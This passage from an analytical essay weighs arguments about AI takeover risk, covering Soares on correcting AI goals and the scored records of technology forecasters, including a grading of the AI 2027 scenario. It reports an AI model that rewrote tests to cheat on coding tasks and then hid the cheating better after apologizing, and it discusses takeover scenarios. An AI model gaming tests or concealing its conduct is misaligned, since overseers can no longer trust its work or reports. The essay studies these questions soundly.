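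Soares had a better reason than a lack of ideas for concluding that "it doesn't look like there's any easy fixes". He and his colleagues had looked for a way to build an AI that would let people correct it if they had given it the wrong goal. They worked with toy models, which are simplified mathematical versions of the problem, and every solution people proposed had a flaw. Soares argued that if the problem were easy in real life, "there would be some reflection of the clever idea" in the toy models.

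In effect, Soares states Wykstra's condition and claims to meet it. The claim is convincing for a short, elegant rule that would make any AI accept correction, because mathematicians working on the simplest version of the problem would have had a good chance of finding one. But the solution might instead be a combination of many training methods that each help a little, and there is no reason to expect a trace of that in a toy model.

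Some of what Soares says elsewhere in the interview makes the failed search look like weaker evidence. He complains that the world never rallied behind alignment research and that he couldn't get enough eminent mathematicians interested. A solution that few people have looked for could easily remain hidden. He also says that whenever AI solves a problem, people learn that the problem was easier than they had thought. He hadn't expected one program that wasn't very smart to do as many things as ChatGPT can. Researchers had failed to see an easy way to make a machine hold a conversation, even though one existed.

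But most of his case doesn't depend on the search. He points out that developers train AI systems without designing what is inside them, so they can't find and delete an unwanted drive as they would a line of code. He describes an Anthropic model that cheated on programming tasks by rewriting the tests. When users objected, it apologized, then cheated again and hid it better. He also compares training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat because that taste kept their ancestors healthy. Once people could make their own food, they invented products like Oreos, which satisfy the taste but aren't healthy.

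These reasons are like the ones Andreessen and LeCun gave on the other side, and people can dispute them in the same way. Evolution is a single example, and nobody was supervising it. Developers can retrain a model if they don't like what it does. Soares doubts that this works, because he thinks it mostly replaces one set of odd drives with another or hides them. Researchers can check that claim about training.

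Soares also explains why the helpfulness of today's AI doesn't reassure him. An AI will be helpful if developers have succeeded in making it care about the right things, but it will also be helpful for now if it cares about strange things that happened to go along with good scores in training. Both theories predict the same behavior, so, as with the doctor's needle, he takes the behavior as no evidence for either. This argument would be more convincing if the two theories predicted helpfulness equally strongly. But an AI with strange drives would probably slip more often than one without, and Soares himself cites such slips as evidence that the strange drives exist. A long period without slips should therefore count against his theory, at least a little.

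### Can the unforeseeable help only one side?

A skeptical theist's claim that nobody can tell what God would do also undermines many arguments *for* God, because they assume that God would probably create a world with life in it, or would want people to know about him. Climenhaga (2025), in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, argues that skeptical theists should therefore be agnostics. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of God given the world's evils depends on how probable those evils would be if God existed. People who say they have no idea how probable the evils would be therefore can't have a view about how probable God is given those evils. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (2025) takes up his argument and concludes that skeptical theists who want to remain theists should give up the claim that the probability of the evils if God existed is unknowable.

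Some risk proponents are in a similar position. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how anyone can understand a machine that is "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". If Warwick means this literally, nobody can say that the machine will want more resources or see people as an obstacle. It might do something that makes no sense to us and leave us alone. Yudkowsky avoids this problem because he claims to foresee the outcome, and says only that how it will come about is unforeseeable. But he then needs positive reasons to expect that outcome, and can't appeal to the machine's unpredictability when someone disputes them.

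Unforeseen possibilities do make very confident estimates harder to defend. If Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million covers every route to extinction by a rogue AI within a century, then the routes he hasn't thought of must have a combined probability of less than 1 in 10 million. Someone who is 99 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone must think the unforeseen ways for things to go well add up to less than 1 percent. Both are strong claims about things nobody has thought of, though Ng's would be a hundred thousand times stronger.

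The unforeseeable does favor risk proponents in one respect. An AI might find a route to takeover that no human ever thinks of, but a method for making AI safe is no use until somebody finds it. So if nobody can describe a safety method that works, that is a good reason not to build a superintelligence this year, and a skeptic can't answer it by saying that there may be methods nobody has thought of.

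He can answer that people often manage things without being able to say how. Parents raised decent children for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of child development, and nobody could have described a method that was sure to work. Soares would reply that children start out with human brains.

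## What the record of past predictions shows

How much weight to give a failure to imagine a path to AI takeover depends on how often people miss things that are coming and how often they imagine things that aren't. The figures for both have so far been guesses. History might supply better ones, since people have been forecasting technology for more than a century and many of the forecast dates have passed. Famous mistakes show how forecasts go wrong, but they can't show how often, because people remember them for being mistakes. Systematic scoring of past forecasts comes closer to giving a rate.

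### Rutherford and Szilard

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of getting energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). He had good reason to think so. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

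The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he was at a London street corner that afternoon when he thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself. The first such chain reaction took place in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

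The street-corner story may be too neat. The historian who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that its exact timing is disputed, and he asks whether anyone should have taken Szilard more seriously. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and more than five years passed before physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that made the chain reaction possible. A skeptic in 1934 could have correctly objected that nobody had shown him a complete mechanism.

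Szilard had recently read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, and later recalled that it hadn't occurred to him that the story might come true. He gave it about as much weight as Ng gives stories about AI takeover. He changed his mind because of a single physical step that he could check.

By some accounts, Rutherford was talking only about the means and knowledge of 1933. If so, he was right, because nobody could have built a reactor with them. "I don't see any plausible path" is similarly defensible if it refers only to today's AI. But Ng's estimate for the Senate covered the next hundred years, which leaves a lot of time for somebody to find a path.

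### Kasparov and the machine

In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold his title. Two top grandmasters had already lost games to computers. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" One reason he gave was that such a machine was unimaginable. He asked the interviewer, "can you imagine a machine conducting this interview instead of you?"

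*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes what happened next. In February 1996, Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way Kasparov had thought no computer would, and won the game. He called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". He still won the match and decided he had a few years left, but Deep Blue beat him in their next match, in 1997.

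Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov expected a chess machine to play like a person with the intuition taken out. Deep Blue did lack intuition, but it searched so many positions that it found the moves a person would need intuition to find. So Kasparov was wrong to think the machine needed it. A skeptic who says that AI can't take control because it has no craving for power may be making the same mistake. But Deep Blue's programmers gave it the aim of winning, so its victory is evidence only about skill, not about what aims an AI would have if nobody chose them.

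### Nerve and imagination

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken dismissals into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics had already been published. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster doesn't allow for the possibility that a vital fact is still undiscovered.

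Kasparov's mistaken prediction was mostly a failure of nerve, since computers had been getting better at chess for decades and had begun to beat grandmasters. Rutherford's, if he meant his remark to cover the future, was a failure of imagination, because nobody knew about fission yet.

A critic can correct a failure of nerve by pointing to the neglected facts, as risk proponents try to do when they show skeptics experiments like the one on o3. Nobody can correct a failure of imagination this way at the time, because the necessary fact is not yet known. Forecasters can only allow for it by being less confident.

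Clarke's categories don't help much to decide whether a given skeptic is wrong, because he based them on dismissals that had already been proved wrong. In 1933 a physicist who dismissed atomic power and one who dismissed perpetual motion would have sounded much the same.

### Vivid forecasts that failed

People have also described in detail many things that never happened. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, partly because farmers in Asia were adopting new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich pictured the disaster clearly but underestimated the ways it could be avoided, so his mistake was also partly a failure to conceive of something.

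In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year, so that people could live indefinitely. He extrapolated from his claim that medicine was already adding almost half a year annually. The programmer Dan Luu found that the true figure was about 0.3 years for the world and 0.2 for the United States.

Hinton, now one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* features this forecast prominently, alongside Elon Musk's confident 2019 prediction that Tesla would have driverless taxis on the road the following year. Hinton had a plausible account of how AI would replace radiologists, and AI did get good at reading scans. But hospitals still needed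 radiologists, because their job involves more than that. A person can see how a machine might do the main task of a job and still overlook the rest of the work.

Some of the harms people feared from AI itself have also been smaller than expected so far. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the writers of *AI 2027* as conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

### Scoring the futurists

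Judging a forecaster on more than anecdotes requires collecting their predictions without knowing which came true, then grading them all. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes one attempt. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He chose Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction and not for having been right.

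The research firm Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find. Its graders marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it had departed from what people expected at the time. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Same share for difficult predictions |
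|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asimov** | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| **Clarke** | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| **Heinlein** | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very safe. For example, he predicted that nobody would have invented time travel.

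In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, a report for Arb, Leech (2022) concluded that the three science fiction writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky agreed, but thought today's AI forecasts deserved more trust because the writers had made their predictions off the cuff, while AI forecasters had surveyed experts and spent thousands of hours on the arguments.

Luu reached a much more negative conclusion with a different sample. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to check. Kurzweil got 7 percent right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu thought they failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. For contrast, he graded the programmer Steve Yegge, who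 got about 50 percent right on nine predictions about his own industry. But Luu picked Yegge because he remembered him as someone who had predicted well, so that figure isn't comparable with the others.

A forecaster's measured accuracy depends at least as much on who grades the predictions as on who made them. An article by Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy, but Luu graded the same list that the article relied on and got 7 percent. Karnofsky cites a third grading, of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false, while among those for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

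Forecasters can also raise or lower their success rate by choosing safer or bolder predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months. Of 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Its 48 percent success rate is about the same as Clarke's, although he was predicting decades further ahead. The similarity probably has more to do with how bold each chose to be than with how well either could foresee the future.

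### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* is a better test than most takeover stories because it includes dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. Scores on one coding test had reached 74.5 percent by the middle of 2025, compared with 85 percent in the story, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story's figure. Most of the descriptive predictions had held up, including one that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

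By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace its story predicted. The chapter for early 2026, about AI taking over coding, was nearly right, but the chapter for mid-2026 was wrong in predicting that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects. The project said its largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, although it doubted that the survey it used measured this well.

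Then reality moved ahead of the story on the measure that matters most to its plot, AI's contribution to AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on an estimate by the testing organization METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

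Naam reads the evidence differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. He found that the gap between *AI 2027* and OpenAI's experience widened between June and October. Both findings can be true, since AI could speed up research a great deal while still failing at long, messy projects. But the speedup at Anthropic is an estimate, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and the writers are judging their own forecast.

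*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has an impressive record for a story that some readers took for science fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely for human-level AI, and that their median guesses were somewhat later.

The record so far supports only AI 2027's forecast of how fast AI would improve. The dates it gives for Agent-4's betrayal and the catastrophe that follows haven't arrived yet. Someone could have predicted every revenue figure correctly by extending a trend line and still have no idea whether an AI would turn on its makers.

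### What AI was not going to do

Skeptical forecasts about AI's abilities have done badly over the same period. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution found by AI to one of these problems. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

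Uncertainty about AI's role in mathematics lasted until shortly before a major result was reported. In March 2026, Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, still treated it as an open question how far off a world of machine-made proofs was. By Thanksgiving, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

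Todd, who writes about AI timelines, found the same pattern elsewhere. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. Todd himself had expected fast progress, but he guessed that AI would score 32 percent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 percent by September. He had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. The heads of AI companies made the most accurate predictions, provided that "six months" is read as six to eighteen months.

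Another of Marcus's forecasts is still unresolved. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet that AI would still fail most of five tests in 2029, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000, as Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount. Musk never replied. One test was to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI now does this for some extremely long proofs, but another test requires it to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, so Marcus's forecast may still prove correct.

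Skeptics have been right about other predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Hinton's claim about radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

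These two records conflict mainly because they sample different people. The most prominent predictions are mostly extreme, and extreme predictions usually turn out wrong. Expert surveys include more cautious people, who underestimated AI during two years of unusually fast progress. People can therefore cite whichever record supports their view that AI is overhyped or underestimated.

### What the record leaves out

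Most successful dismissals go unrecorded because nothing happens afterward, as when physicists dismiss a perpetual motion machine. The economist Bryan Caplan's are an exception because he bets on them in public. Luu reports that Caplan has won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by waiting for people to make extreme claims and taking the other side. In one, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after that deadline. His record is evidence of his skill at choosing which claims to bet against. Luu points out that this method could never have predicted a big change before the change was already very likely.

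Forecasters who count their own results can also leave out their failed predictions. Luu observes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right can advertise 20 successes.

A list of undated forecasts also makes people who say "never" look worse than they are, and people who say "one day" look better. Without a date, "a machine will never beat me" can only turn out false, because there is always more time, and for the same reason "a machine will one day beat the champion" can only turn out true. Ng's hundred-year forecast and the dated forecasts in *AI 2027* avoid this problem, although Ng's can't be fully graded until 2123.

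Nearly all the predictions anyone has graded are about what machines can do, or when, and this is the biggest gap in the record. *AI Doomerism in 1879* reproduces a dialogue that the novelist George Eliot published that year about whether machines will supersede humanity. Trost, the optimist, says they can't because "they depend upon us. When we cease, they cease." The narrator replies that machines may one day repair and reproduce themselves, and that a man as energetic as Trost will naturally find it harder to conceive of his own death. But the narrator also admits that nobody, himself included, really believes these ideas.

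Machines can now do much of what the narrator imagined almost a century and a half ago, but the argument is no closer to being settled. Trost could be wrong about everything machines will be able to do and still be right that they will stay under human control. LeCun could likewise be wrong about what machines will be able to do and right that they will want to dominate only if people make them want to. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against doubting a takeover because AI isn't clever enough, but they are little evidence against LeCun's claim about what machines will want.

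### What rates the record allows

Karnofsky's hit rates measure the share of each writer's predictions that came true. Judging how much a failure to imagine something should count requires a different figure, the share of actual events that a person had conceived of. To find it for Asimov, a researcher would need a list of what happened that somebody had drawn up without looking at his predictions, and Arb had no reason to make one.

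The shares do say something about how strongly a success should count, but only with a guess about how often such predictions come true in general. The three writers together got 171 right and 218 wrong, or 44 percent. Dividing the odds of being right by the odds beforehand gives the likelihood ratio:

| If predictions of this kind come true this often | Ratio for the three writers (44% right) | Ratio for Kurzweil, as Luu graded him (7% right) |
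|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 0.2 |

So a prediction could be strong evidence, worthless, or even a reason to expect the opposite, and nobody knows which row is right. The ratio for merely conceiving of something is presumably closer to 1, because all of these men could conceive of far more than they were willing to predict. The false alarm rate is even harder to estimate, because that would require a list of everything that never happened, including things nobody thought of.

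The record is more useful for judging failures to imagine a development. If being able to imagine something is any evidence that it will happen, the likelihood ratio for a failure lies between 1 and the share of real developments that people miss. If experts miss 40 percent of them, their failure to imagine a development can reduce its odds to no less than 40 percent of what they were, even if experts never raise a false alarm.

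Past predictions offer only limited evidence on whether 40 percent is a fair guess. Rutherford, Newcomb and Kasparov were experts, but people remember their predictions because they were wrong. The survey of AI researchers is better evidence because it recorded a thousand answers before anyone knew the outcome, and at least half of them were decades too late. But it covers only one event, and someone who answered "2054" may have seen a path and thought it was long. Still, nothing in the record suggests that experts foresee 98 percent of what is coming in a new field, which is about what a skeptic would need for "I can't see how" to be strong evidence.

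With a floor of 0.4, someone who starts with a 10 percent chance of takeover, looks hard for a path and finds none should end up no lower than about 4 percent on that evidence alone. A skeptic could argue for a lower floor by showing that he has been unusually good at foreseeing how new technologies escape control. As far as anyone has recorded, no one on either side has such a track record.
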